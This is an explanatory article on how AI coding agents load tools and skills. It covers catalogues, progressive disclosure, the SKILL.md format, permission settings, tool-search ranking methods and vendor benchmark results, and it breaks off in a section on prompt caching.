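# How AI agents are given tools and skills: gradual loading, manual or automatic invocation, and permissions

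## What are tools and skills, and why not show an agent all of them at once?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before it continues, until it finishes the task or stops for some other reason. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles what the model reads, runs the tool calls the model requests, and enforces permissions. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex pair a model with a harness.

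A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window has to hold the user's request, the conversation so far, any files the agent has opened, and the descriptions of its tools. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build such systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out that stored memories and written procedures compete for the same space. An agent can easily have more tools and procedures than its model can usefully read, so many harnesses show the model a catalogue, which is a short list of names and descriptions, and load the details when a task calls for them.

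### A tool call from start to finish

A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model calls it. Its definition consists of a name, a plain-language description, and a schema that specifies its inputs. *Tool use with Claude*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives the example of `get_weather`, which has a one-sentence description and one required input, a location. The harness sends this definition to the model together with a user's question about the weather in San Francisco.

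The model replies with a structured request containing the tool's name and the input "San Francisco, CA", plus a code indicating that it stopped writing to request a tool. The harness can check the request against the schema and its permission rules. If the request passes, the harness runs the lookup and gets back "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". It then resends the tool definition and the question to the model, along with the model's request and the result. This time the model answers the user in a sentence. On a longer task it might request another tool instead, and the harness would repeat these steps until the model replied without a tool request.

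Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model sees only a tool's definition and the result of a call, never the code behind them. This is true even of tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. The software outside the model that runs the calls therefore has to enforce any limit on what an agent may do. Because the model can't see the code, it picks a tool mostly by the few words of its name and description.

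A well-formed request can still be wrong. If the user asks about the weather without naming a city, some Claude models may fill in New York, and a schema check will accept that because New York is a valid location. By default, the model also decides whether to call a tool, though the application can change a setting to require a call.

### Tools, skills and MCP

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a class of tasks. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and many other companies now use, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md with a name, a description and the instructions. It may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. For example, a skill might cover deploying a website, which means putting a new version online. The instructions in its SKILL.md might be to run the tests, build the pages, upload them to the live server, and then open the home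 page to check that it loads. Once the model has read the instructions, they guide what it does next, but it still carries out each step through an ordinary tool call, such as a shell command.

So a tool call reads or changes something outside the model, while loading a skill changes only the text from which the model reasons. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on skills, liken the difference to that between a system call, which is one fixed service of an operating system, and a library routine. They define a skill formally as a tuple:

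S = (C, π, T, R)

Here C is the applicability condition, a function that returns 1 if the skill fits the agent's current observations and goal, and 0 if it does not. The policy π maps the agent's observations and past actions to its next action or to another skill. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished or failed. R is the interface, which consists of the skill's name, its parameters and what it returns. For the deploy skill, C would return 1 when the user wants a finished change to go live, π would be the four steps, and T would be satisfied once the home page loads or a step fails. Jiang and colleagues argue that each part is necessary. Without T, for instance, the caller would have no signal to resume its own work.

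Real SKILL.md files meet this definition only loosely. The description serves as C, but it is prose that a model interprets, so it may not always give the same answer. An author can also leave out T. Skills can include code, which slightly blurs the line between instruction and action. Anthropic's engineering post *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill that includes a Python script for extracting form fields. The agent can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context window.

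Tools can come with the harness. An agent can also connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The MCP documentation compares it to a USB-C port, since one standard plug replaces a custom connection for every pair of devices. Companies run MCP servers for their products, and any application that supports the protocol can use them. Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are data for the model to read, and prompts, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines as ready-made templates or instructions.

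*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes how those tools reach the model. The application asks each connected server for its list of tools and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each. It adds the server's name to each tool's name, so that two servers can both offer a "search" tool without a clash, and sends the whole collection to the model with the user's request. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in the company's directory. MCP standardises how tool definitions arrive but doesn't specify how many of them a model should read.

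### What it costs to show everything

Sending every full definition at the start is called eager loading, and the plainest objection to it is the space it takes. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives figures for a setup with five servers:

| Server | Tools | Tokens (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 |
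| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 |

That comes to 58 tools and about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything, or more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window. Anthropic has seen tool definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems. The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens they use, because long descriptions and elaborate schemas take up more. A Slack tool in this list averages about 1,900 tokens and a GitHub tool about 740, and elsewhere Anthropic estimates that 50 tools take up only 10,000 to 20,000 tokens.

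The loop makes this worse because the harness resends the definitions with every request. Over ten rounds with the five-server setup, the model processes about 550,000 tokens of definitions. Caching can lower the price of the repeats, but the definitions still take up space in the context window.

The other objection is that a longer list makes choosing the right tool harder. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses its title as the term for the harm that comes from showing a model tools that are plausible but wrong for the current decision, including tools that will be right later. In a deployment, for example, the agent needs the upload tool at the third step, but using it at the first,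 before the tests have run, would be a serious mistake.

How much a long tool list hurts performance is less certain than how many tokens it uses. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar results. Two found that models called functions less accurately as the number of tools grew or as similar tools were added, and a third, RAG-MCP, found clear degradation between 1 and 11,100 tools. *ComplexMCP* (2026) tested four models on a set of tasks while adding more and more irrelevant tools. Success rates fell for several of the four models, one of which, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has since retired from its own platform. Anthropic also states in its documentation that accuracy declines once a model has more than 30 to 50 tools loaded, but it gives no data for that threshold, and it sells a remedy. It seems safe to conclude that long tool lists hurt some models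 on some tasks, but not to treat any particular number as a limit for current models.

Neither objection matters much for a small set of tools. Anthropic advises that with fewer than about ten tools, loading them all at the start is usually faster because the agent doesn't need an extra step to find them.

### Progressive disclosure, from menus to skills

The usual remedy is called progressive disclosure, a term from interface design. Jakob Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* defines it as showing people the most important options first and the specialised ones only on request. For example, a phone camera might open with a shutter button and keep its manual settings in a separate mode. Apple included a section on the technique in its 1992 Macintosh interface guidelines.

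Nielsen traces the evidence to a 1984 experiment by John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers at IBM. They disabled the advanced functions of a commercial word processor for some beginners, who learned to type a letter faster and did better on a comprehension test than beginners with the full program. Those with the full program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted version made impossible. Nielsen also argues from Hick's law, under which the time a person needs to choose among n equally likely options grows with log₂(n + 1). Going from 30 options to 3 lowers that quantity from about 5 to 2, which reduces the effort of deciding by roughly 60 percent.

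Neither finding transfers directly to agents. Hick's law describes human reaction times, but a long list causes a model to choose wrongly more than it slows the model down. Carroll and Carrithers blocked functions without fully hiding them. The IBM beginners could still pick a forbidden item from the menu, and the program then displayed a message that it was not available. The difference between blocking and hiding a function matters a good deal for agents.

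Anthropic brought the idea to agents in October 2025 with Agent Skills, and described progressive disclosure in its engineering post as the format's core design principle. The harness puts each skill's name and description in the context window at the start, and the model reads the full instructions and any further files only if the task seems to need them. Anthropic compares this to a manual with a table of contents, chapters and an appendix. Tools can be loaded the same way, using a search tool that fetches definitions during a task. Nielsen warned that people fail to discover features that a design has hidden, and a model can likewise miss a skill it needs when it has only a one-line description.

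Other vendors took up the format quickly. Anthropic published it as an open standard on December 18, 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the standard's home page already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code as adopters, but not OpenAI. Two days later he reported that OpenAI had added skills to its Codex documentation. *The Codex CLI Skills Ecosystem* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, put the number of supporting platforms at over 30 by early 2026, though that is one person's count.

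### Seeing a skill, starting it, and what it may then do

An agent with a catalogue has three settings that are easy to confuse but work independently, as the deploy skill shows.

Visibility is whether the harness shows the skill to the model. If the harness leaves the deploy skill out of the catalogue, the model has no information that the skill exists and will not pick it.

Invocation refers to who or what may start the skill. With automatic selection, the harness lets the model load the skill whenever a request seems to match the description. With manual invocation, the harness reserves the skill for a person, who starts it by name, for example by typing `/deploy-website`. With forced use, the application requires the skill for every task of a certain type.

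Permission covers what the agent may do after the skill has started. The harness might let the test command run freely, stop for a person's approval before the upload, and block any command that deletes files from the live server. These rules apply to tool calls whether or not a skill prompted them.

A team can combine these settings. For example, it might hide the deploy skill from the model and have staff start it by hand, or let the model start the skill but require approval before the upload. However, one setting can't replace another. Hiding the deploy skill does not prevent a deployment, because an agent with a shell and the server's password can write its own upload command, and it will do so without seeing the skill's instruction to run the tests first. Blocking the upload does not hide the skill, so the model may load the instructions, run the tests, build the pages and then fail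 at the upload. And a person who types `/deploy-website` has asked for a deployment but has not approved each command the model will choose along the way.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation makes similar distinctions for tools. It describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person's prompting. It suggests that applications let users choose which tools to make available, show approval dialogs for individual calls, and offer settings that approve certain safe operations in advance. The first governs visibility and the other two govern permission. All of them are optional, so the protocol alone does not ensure that anyone reviews a call. The skill format has an `allowed-tools` field, in which an author can list the tools a skill may use, but Willison quotes the specification as calling the field "experimental" and cautioning that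 support may vary between agents. The same deploy skill may therefore change the live server without approval in one product and wait for approval in another.

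## How is a skill loaded, step by step?

Progressive disclosure has three stages, which Agent Skills calls discovery, activation and execution. The model receives the skill's name and description at discovery, the instructions in SKILL.md at activation, and any other files it needs from the skill's folder during execution.

### What is in a SKILL.md file

The file opens with a few labelled fields between two lines of hyphens, a block known as frontmatter. The instructions come after it in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Here is an invented file for the deploy skill:

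```markdown
---
name: deploy-website
description: Publishes a new version of the company website. Use when the user asks to deploy, release or publish finished changes to the site.
---

# Deploying the website

1. Run `npm test`. Stop if any test fails.
2. Run `npm run build`.
3. Run `npm run upload`.
4. Run `python scripts/check_site.py`.

If any page fails to load, read `references/rollback.md`
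and follow it to restore the previous version.
```

The folder also holds the two files that these instructions mention. The script `check_site.py` requests every page of the site and prints the addresses of those that fail, and `rollback.md` explains how to bring back the old version.

The Agent Skills *Specification* limits a skill's name to 64 lowercase letters, digits or hyphens and requires it to match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its good example lists the operations (extracting text, filling in forms, merging files) and includes words a user is likely to type.

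Four optional fields hold a licence, the software the skill needs, extra data for particular products, and the experimental `allowed-tools` list. The body has no required structure, but the specification recommends keeping it under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens and moving detailed reference material to separate files. SKILL.md should point to those files directly, so that the model doesn't have to open one file to find another. Willison reported that Anthropic, which had controlled the format, donated the standard in October 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP.

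Harnesses differ in how they treat a faulty skill file. The Agent Skills guide for developers advises skipping any skill that has no description, since the model would have no basis for choosing it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code still loads a skill when it can't parse the frontmatter, but leaves all the fields empty. A person can then start the skill by typing its name, but the model can't select it automatically because it never receives the description. The most common error of this kind is a colon in an unquoted value.

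### From the catalogue to the finished task

When a session starts, the harness searches for files named SKILL.md, usually in one set of folders that belongs to the project and another that belongs to the user. It copies each skill's name and description into the catalogue, using roughly 50 to 100 tokens per skill, and adds brief instructions for loading a skill. The catalogue normally goes either in the system prompt, which is the standing text at the top of the context, or in the description of a tool for loading skills.

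If a project has skills in a subfolder of the folder where the user started Claude Code, the harness adds them to the catalogue only when the model first reads or edits a file in that subfolder.

Suppose the user now asks the agent to put a new pricing page live.

| Step | What happens | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session starts | The name and description of every skill in the catalogue |
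| 2 | The user asks for the pricing page to go live | The user's message |
| 3 | The model chooses `deploy-website` | The model's request for the skill, and the instructions in SKILL.md |
| 4 | The model runs the tests, the build and the upload | Three commands and whatever each one prints |
| 5 | The model runs `check_site.py` | The command and one line of output: "41 pages checked, 1 failed: /pricing" |
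| 6 | The model reads `rollback.md` | The full text of that file |
| 7 | The model restores the old version and tells the user | The commands, their output and the answer |

If every page had loaded at step 5, the model would not have read `rollback.md`. Anthropic's engineering post describes a similar sequence for its PDF skill, which keeps the instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, `forms.md`. The model opens that file when a user wants a form filled in, so the instructions don't take up context when a user only wants to merge two PDFs.

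At step 3, most harnesses let the model match the request to a skill description instead of searching for keywords. A simple keyword rule would have failed here, because the user said "put live" and the description uses the words "deploy, release or publish".

Adobe's design agent uses a program to help match requests to skills. *Designer-RSI* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 139 skills. Users write long requests about the subject of a design, but the skill descriptions are about editing operations. A language model first reduces the request to at most six core operations. The program then counts the words these operations share with each skill and flags the best two to four matches in a compact catalogue, and the agent decides which of them to load.

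### Running a script without reading it

At step 5, the model writes only the command `python scripts/check_site.py`. The harness passes it to the operating system, which starts the Python interpreter, and the interpreter reads the code from the disk. When the program finishes, the harness copies its printed output into the context. A 500-line script that prints one line therefore adds only the command and that line. The data the script handles stays out of the context too, so `check_site.py` can fetch 41 pages without any of their text passing through the model.

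The saving depends on what the script prints. If `check_site.py` printed the full source of every page, all of it would go into the context window unless something limited it. Claude Code does this by saving very long output to a file and giving the model the file's location and a short preview.

Scripts have other advantages besides saving space. Anthropic points out that a model can sort a list by rewriting it in order, but an ordinary sorting program uses far less computation and works the same way every time.

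The model does need to read a script to repair or adapt it, and the code then takes up context like any other text. Anthropic advises skill authors to make clear whether the model should run a script or read it as reference material. In December 2025, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex to run or patch existing scripts instead of retyping large blocks of code, in instructions that Willison quoted.

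Claude Code also lets an author put a command in SKILL.md for the harness to run before the model receives the instructions. For example, a skill for reviewing changes might include `git diff HEAD`, which lists a programmer's uncommitted edits. The harness replaces the command with its output, so the instructions already contain the current edits when the model receives them. If the command returns an error, the harness normally abandons the load and the model gets none of the skill's instructions.

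### What a set of skills costs

The number of tokens that skills take up in the context window is approximately:

tokens = D + B + F

D is the total length of the descriptions in the catalogue, including those of skills the agent never uses. B is the total length of the bodies the agent has loaded, and F is the total length of the bundled files it has read.

If an agent has 50 skills with 100-token descriptions and 4,000-token bodies, D is 50 × 100, or 5,000 tokens. If it uses one skill and reads no other files, B is 4,000 and the total is 9,000 tokens. Reading a 2,000-token reference file would raise the total to 11,000. Eager loading would put all 50 bodies in the context at the start. That would take 50 × 4,000, or 200,000 tokens, and fill a 200,000-token context window.

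Each additional skill the agent uses adds 4,000 tokens, so eager loading uses fewer tokens only if a single session uses at least 49 of the 50 skills. With a few short skills the difference is small, as it is with a few tools.

The percentage of tokens saved falls as the agent loads skills. *Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills* (Nigam and Saboo, 2026) gives the example of an agent with ten skills whose instructions total 10,000 tokens. With a catalogue, the agent starts with about 1,000 tokens, a reduction of 90 percent. If the ten skills are equally long, loading one brings the total to about 2,000 tokens and the reduction to 80 percent.

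Like tool definitions, skill text goes back to the model with every request, so the difference grows over a session. Suppose the agent in the 50-skill example makes 20 requests and loads its one skill after the first. The model then processes the descriptions 20 times and the body 19 times, for a total of 176,000 tokens, compared with 4 million under eager loading.

### How different products load skills

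The simplest way to load a skill is to let the model open SKILL.md as it would any other file. Codex's catalogue lists each skill's name, description and file location. The December 2025 instructions told the model to read only as much of SKILL.md as it needed to follow the workflow, but OpenAI's *Agent Skills* now states that Codex reads the whole file after selecting a skill.

When Anthropic introduced skills, Claude Code also loaded them by reading files. In the engineering post, the model runs a shell command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md. Anthropic's current documentation instead describes a dedicated Skill tool. When the model calls this tool, the harness fills in any arguments and command output, then adds the finished instructions to the conversation.

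A dedicated tool gives the harness more control over what the model receives. The harness can limit the tool's input to the names of real skills, which prevents the model from requesting an invented one. It can also remove the frontmatter and list the bundled files without opening them. An agent that can't read files directly, as is often the case on a remote server, needs such a tool.

Agent frameworks tend to provide a separate tool for each stage. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) originally generated three, as Nigam and Saboo describe: `list_skills` for the catalogue, `load_skill` for the instructions and `load_skill_resource` for bundled files. Google's current documentation also lists `run_skill_script`. Cloudflare puts the catalogue in the system prompt and offers three similar tools, according to its *Agent Skills*. Microsoft's Agent Framework also has three tools.

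| Framework | Loads the instructions | Reads a bundled file | Runs a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | `load_skill` | `load_skill_resource` | `run_skill_script` |
| Cloudflare | `activate_skill` | `read_skill_resource` | `run_skill_script` |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | `load_skill` | `read_skill_resource` | `run_skill_script` |

The names are nearly the same, but the defaults differ. In Google's framework, the prompt instructs the model to load a skill's instructions before using the skill and to follow them exactly. Since this is only text in the prompt, the model may still not comply. Microsoft's framework always shows the model `load_skill`, but it shows the other two tools only if at least one skill has files or scripts for them to handle. On Cloudflare, scripts run only if the developer sets up a program to run them. Even then, they have no network access by default and stop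 after 30 seconds. The deploy skill would load there, but `check_site.py` couldn't request any pages until the developer allowed network access.

Microsoft has also tried delivering skills from outside services over MCP. *From Specialist Agents to Distributed Skills over MCP* (Stocchi, 2026) starts from a ski resort demonstration in which an advisor agent consults specialist agents for weather, safety, coaching and lift traffic. In the original design, the weather specialist has its own model, which reads the question, calls the weather tools and writes a reply for the advisor to interpret. In the new design, the weather service has no model and publishes a description, a SKILL.md file and a set of MCP tools. When the advisor loads the weather instructions, it also receives the weather tools' definitions and calls the tools itself.

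This avoids running a second model, but the advisor's context window must now hold the weather instructions and the tool definitions. The cost formula needs another term for any skill that includes tools. Stocchi still recommends a separate agent when the specialist needs its own model, private context or a long workflow.

### When the descriptions don't fit

The specification has the harness load every skill's name and description at startup but has no rule for a catalogue that grows too large. Harness developers have set their own limits. Claude Code allots the catalogue 1 percent of the model's context window by default. Codex allots about 2 percent, or 8,000 characters if the window's size is unknown.

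With a 200,000-token window, those limits come to about 2,000 tokens in Claude Code and 4,000 in Codex. The descriptions in the 50-skill example take up 5,000 tokens, so neither product would show them all in full. A million-token window would raise the limits to about 10,000 and 20,000, and all the descriptions would fit in both products.

Claude Code and Codex make cuts differently. Claude Code keeps every skill's name but drops whole descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. In the example, at least 30 of the 50 skills would appear as bare names. Codex first shortens the descriptions, which in the example would have to lose about a fifth of their length on average. If that isn't enough, it leaves some skills out of the catalogue and displays a warning. Claude Code's method favours skills that already get used, so a new or rarely needed skill may lose the description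 that would have led the model to choose it.

In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley describes this happening to a Claude Code user with 84 skills installed. Five of them, including `typeset` and `web-performance`, reached the model without descriptions, although their files contained good ones. Crosley found the problem by accident and concluded that the five could never have started automatically. That may be too strong, because the model could infer what a skill does from a name such as `web-performance`, though not from a vaguer one. Crosley also reports seeing no warning. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code does write one, but only to a debugging log that most users have no reason to open.

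Users of Claude Code can raise the limit, turn off skills they don't need, or choose which ones appear by name only. Authors can put a skill's main use at the beginning of its description, as both Anthropic and OpenAI advise, so that the model still sees it if the harness shortens the description. This doesn't help if the harness drops the description entirely. Claude Code also cuts each entry at 1,536 characters, even if the catalogue has room for more. These limits don't affect the body of a skill, which the model still receives once it has chosen the skill.

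### How long the instructions stay

In Claude Code, the body of a skill enters the conversation as a single message and stays there for later turns, but any tool approvals that came with the skill lapse when the user sends another message. The harness doesn't reread the file on its own. If the model loads the same skill again and the text is unchanged, the harness adds a short note that the skill is already present. If the text has changed, for example because a command inside it produced new output, the harness adds the whole body again, and the context then holds both versions.

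A long session eventually fills the context window. Many harnesses then compact the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, which can easily lose the exact steps of a procedure. If that happened to the deploy skill just after the upload, the agent might finish without checking the pages. The Agent Skills guide warns that this loss causes no visible error, because the model continues without the instructions. It recommends that harnesses mark skill text and exempt it from compaction.

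After compaction, Claude Code restores the latest copy of each skill that the session has used, but only the first 5,000 tokens of each and no more than 25,000 tokens in all. It starts with the most recently used skill, so in a session that has used many, the least recently used could be dropped entirely. Because longer skills lose their endings, Anthropic tells authors to put the most important instructions near the top. If instructions are missing, the user can invoke the skill again to restore the full text. Anthropic describes this protection only for the body of SKILL.md, so the contents of a file like `rollback.md` may survive only as far as the summary covers them.

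Keeping the text in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will continue to follow it. Anthropic suggests phrasing guidance that applies throughout a task with wording such as "Run the tests after every edit" instead of "Run the tests", which a model may treat as a step it has already completed. It recommends a hook for a rule that must hold every time. A hook is a command that the harness runs whenever a certain event occurs, regardless of what the model does.

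Instructions can also stay in the context window too long. A deployment procedure is of little use once the agent has moved on to writing documentation, but it still takes up space. Solace, a company that makes messaging software, gives its agents an `unload_skill` tool, which removes a skill's instructions and any tools that came with it. In Claude Code, an author can instead have a skill run in a subagent, a separate agent with its own context window. The subagent receives the body of the skill as its task, does the work and returns a summary, so the full instructions never enter the main conversation. The subagent can't see that conversation, so SKILL.md has to contain everything the task requires.

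## How can an agent find a tool it has not yet been shown?

A skill catalogue gives the model a line or two about every skill. A similar catalogue of 2,000 tools, at 50 tokens per entry, would fill half of a 200,000-token context window. Tool search avoids this by giving the model a tool that finds other tools. The model describes what it needs, and the search adds the matching definitions to the context during the task.

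### From a query to a tool call

Suppose an agent has 1,000 tools, including several for Jira, a program that teams use to track bugs and other work. The new pricing page has failed to load, and the user asks the agent to create a Jira ticket about it. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page in its developer documentation, describes the steps that follow:

1. The application sends all 1,000 definitions to Anthropic's API and marks the ones to hold back with `defer_loading: true`. It also sends a search tool, which it must leave unmarked.
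2. The API keeps the marked definitions out of the context. The model sees the user's request, the search tool and any other unmarked tools.
3. The model calls the search tool with a query, such as "create a Jira ticket".
4. The API compares the query with each tool's name and description and with the names and descriptions of its inputs. It returns references to the matching tools, up to five by default.
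5. The API expands each reference into a full definition, which the model can now read.
6. The model chooses `jira_create_issue` and calls it in the usual way.

The model doesn't read a deferred tool's definition until a search loads it, but the application still has to include every definition in every request, because the API searches that list. Once a definition has loaded, it stays in the conversation, so the model can call the tool again without another search.

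Deferring a tool changes only whether the model can see it, so the usual permission rules still apply. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent in which a model that already has a deferred tool's full name can call it without searching first. The harness then loads the tool's definition.

The model has to realise that a search is worthwhile. If it sees no Jira tools, it may simply tell the user that it can't create a ticket. Anthropic suggests adding a sentence to the system prompt that lists the kinds of tools available, such as Slack, GitHub and Jira tools. Microsoft, which offers tool search in Foundry, advises developers to tell the agent to search before concluding that it lacks a capability. Even if the model searches, a badly worded query can mislead it. When nothing matches, Anthropic's API returns the same empty list whether the tool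 doesn't exist or the query used the wrong words.

Microsoft's version works with any model that can call tools. It shows the model two tools, `tool_search` and `call_tool`. The model runs the tools it finds through `call_tool` because many harnesses reject a direct call to a tool that was not on the original list.

### Searching by pattern, keyword or meaning

Anthropic provides two search methods, pattern matching and BM25 keyword ranking. Developers can also supply their own, such as embedding search. The three methods can give different results for the same request. Take "create a Jira ticket" and three of the 1,000 tools:

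| Tool | Description |
|---|---|
| `jira_create_issue` | Create an issue in a Jira project |
| `zendesk_create_ticket` | Create a ticket for a customer's question |
| `github_create_issue` | Create an issue in a GitHub repository |

For pattern matching, the model writes a regular expression, a notation in which `.*` stands for any run of characters. The pattern `jira.*ticket` matches none of these tools because the Jira definition uses the word "issue". `create.*ticket` matches only the Zendesk tool, which is the wrong one. The broader pattern `jira` matches the right tool along with every other Jira tool. A pattern either matches a tool or doesn't, so it doesn't rank the matches.

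BM25 ranks tools by the words they share with the query. The score of a definition D for a query Q is a sum over the words q in the query:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × |D| / L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the definition, |D| is the definition's length and L is the average length. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length matter. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. If n of N definitions contain a word, a common version is:

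IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

When a word appears once in a definition of average length, the fraction in the first formula equals 1, and the word adds its IDF to the score. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 definitions contain "create", 30 contain "ticket" and 20 contain "Jira". Their IDFs are about 1.20, 3.49 and 3.89. If we ignore repeated words and differences in length, the Jira tool scores 1.20 + 3.89 = 5.09 and the Zendesk tool scores 1.20 + 3.49 = 4.69. The GitHub tool shares only "create" with the query and scores 1.20.

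The right tool ranks first by a small margin, even though its definition doesn't contain the word "ticket". If 50 definitions contained "Jira", the word's weight would fall to 2.99 and the Zendesk tool would move ahead. Connecting more Jira tools can therefore make each of them harder to find with this query.

Embedding search compares meanings. A separate model converts the query and each tool definition into vectors, long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The search then ranks definitions by how closely their vectors align with the query's. It can match "ticket" with "issue", and might find the Jira tool from a request to "log a bug", even though the request shares no useful word with the tool's definition. However, all three tools create a record of a problem or question, so the two wrong ones may also rank highly. MCPProxy's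 *Why BM25 Outperforms Vector Search for MCP Tool Discovery* raises this objection and adds that embedding search needs extra software. MCPProxy uses keyword search in its own product.

Coding agents mostly use keyword methods to find tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, found that Codex ranks deferred tools with BM25. Claude Code's search accepts keywords or a tool's exact name.

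Any keyword search can miss a tool even when its description is correct. Microsoft gives the example of a tool named `execute_query`, described as "runs a query against the configured database". A user who wants data for a dashboard may use none of those words. Foundry lets developers add search terms such as "dashboard" and "SQL report" to the index. The model doesn't see these terms, so they don't take up context.

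These methods grew out of earlier research on tool retrieval. In 2023, the ToolLLM project collected more than 16,000 web APIs and trained a model to retrieve the ones relevant to an instruction. *Toolshed* (2024) stored tools in a vector database. In 2025, RAG-MCP applied semantic search to MCP tools. MCP-Zero had the agent itself request tools as it worked, choosing first a server and then a tool on that server. Current products work in a similar way.

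### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic introduced its search tool in November 2025 with figures from its own tests. In a setup with more than 50 MCP tools, loading every tool definition at the start used about 77,000 tokens before any work began, of which about 72,000 were the definitions themselves. With tool search, the total was about 8,700 tokens, including roughly 500 for the search tool and 3,000 for the three to five tools it loaded. Anthropic calls this an 85 percent reduction, although the two totals give 89 percent.

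Anthropic also reported that accuracy rose on its internal MCP evaluation:

| Model | All tools loaded | With tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |

Opus 4.5 gained fewer percentage points than the older Opus 4, but it had fewer failures to begin with. Tool search eliminated about half of Opus 4's failures and about 42 percent of Opus 4.5's. Anthropic has not published the tasks, so outsiders can't check whether they resemble ordinary work. Both models are also now old.

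OpenAI reported a smaller saving. It ran 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark with 36 servers connected, and tool search reduced token use by 47 percent without changing accuracy (Vaughan, 2026, *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI*).

### How often the search misses

Two vendors tested Anthropic's search on much larger catalogues soon after its release. Arcade.dev, which sells tools and a platform for running them, loaded 4,027 tools and tried 25 simple requests, such as sending an email or posting a message in Slack. It checked only whether the right tool appeared in the results. Pattern matching found the right tool for 14 requests and BM25 for 16. The missed tools included `Gmail_SendEmail` and `Slack_SendMessage`.

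Stacklok compared Anthropic's search with its own competing product, MCP Optimizer, which combines BM25 with embeddings. A language model wrote a request for each of 2,792 tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose a tool using each search. Stacklok reported that the right tool appeared in the results 98 percent of the time with MCP Optimizer and 48 percent with Anthropic's search. It reported that Claude chose the right tool 94 percent of the time with MCP Optimizer and 34 percent with Anthropic's search.

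Stacklok designed the test, and its own product won by a wide margin, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. Arcade.dev used different requests and still found that Anthropic's search often failed to find the right tool. A test that accepts only one answer may count a suitable near-duplicate as an error. For example, Arcade.dev's list of failures includes a search for `Youtube_SearchVideos` that returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos`.

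Anthropic has since changed its search. In June 2026, its documentation still described pattern matching as case-sensitive by default, so the pattern `gmail` would not have matched the name `Gmail_SendEmail`. Matching now ignores case, and the model can request more than five results, so the 2025 percentages may not apply to the current version.

The number of results a search returns matters a good deal. StackOne, another vendor of agent tools, found that BM25 ranked the right tool first in only 14 percent of its tests on 270 tools, but placed it in the top five in 87 percent. StackOne emphasises the lower figure because it says an agent picks the top result. But in Anthropic's design the model reads all five definitions before choosing, so the higher figure is more relevant.

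Microsoft tested its search on ToolRet, a public benchmark with more than 44,000 tools. It reports Recall@10, the proportion of the relevant tools that appear in the first ten results:

| Method | Web tools | Code tools | Customized tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool search | 46% | 40% | 41% |
| BM25 | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| A neural reranker | 46% | 38% | 49% |

Microsoft presents these figures as a success because its method roughly matches a reranker that needs more expensive hardware, but all three methods missed more than half of the relevant tools. Tools seem to be harder to search for than ordinary documents. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* cites earlier work in which standard retrieval models did notably worse on tools.

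Microsoft says that adding search terms to tool descriptions raised end-to-end accuracy by about 55 percent, to within about 4 percent of the accuracy with every tool loaded. If both figures are relative, accuracy before the change was only about 62 percent of that baseline. Even with the added terms, searching was slightly less accurate than loading every tool, whereas Anthropic reported that searching improved accuracy.

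An independent test points to the same weakness. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used an embedding search to narrow a catalogue to a few dozen candidates. Its recall was 0.65 with 200 tools and 0.44 with 2,000. Rai also ran a small trial of ten tasks with 2,000 tools, which showed how a miss could use up tokens and leave tasks unfinished. When the agent could request more tools without limit, it used about 370,000 tokens per task and completed four of the ten. After Rai limited it to two such requests and let it first search the full catalogue again, it used about 34,000 tokens per task and completed nine.

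An agent is more likely to miss a tool when a task needs several. If a task needs three tools and each search independently has a 90 percent chance of success, the agent will find all three about 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

### Keeping the prompt cache

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges one-tenth of the normal input price for tokens it reads from the cache.

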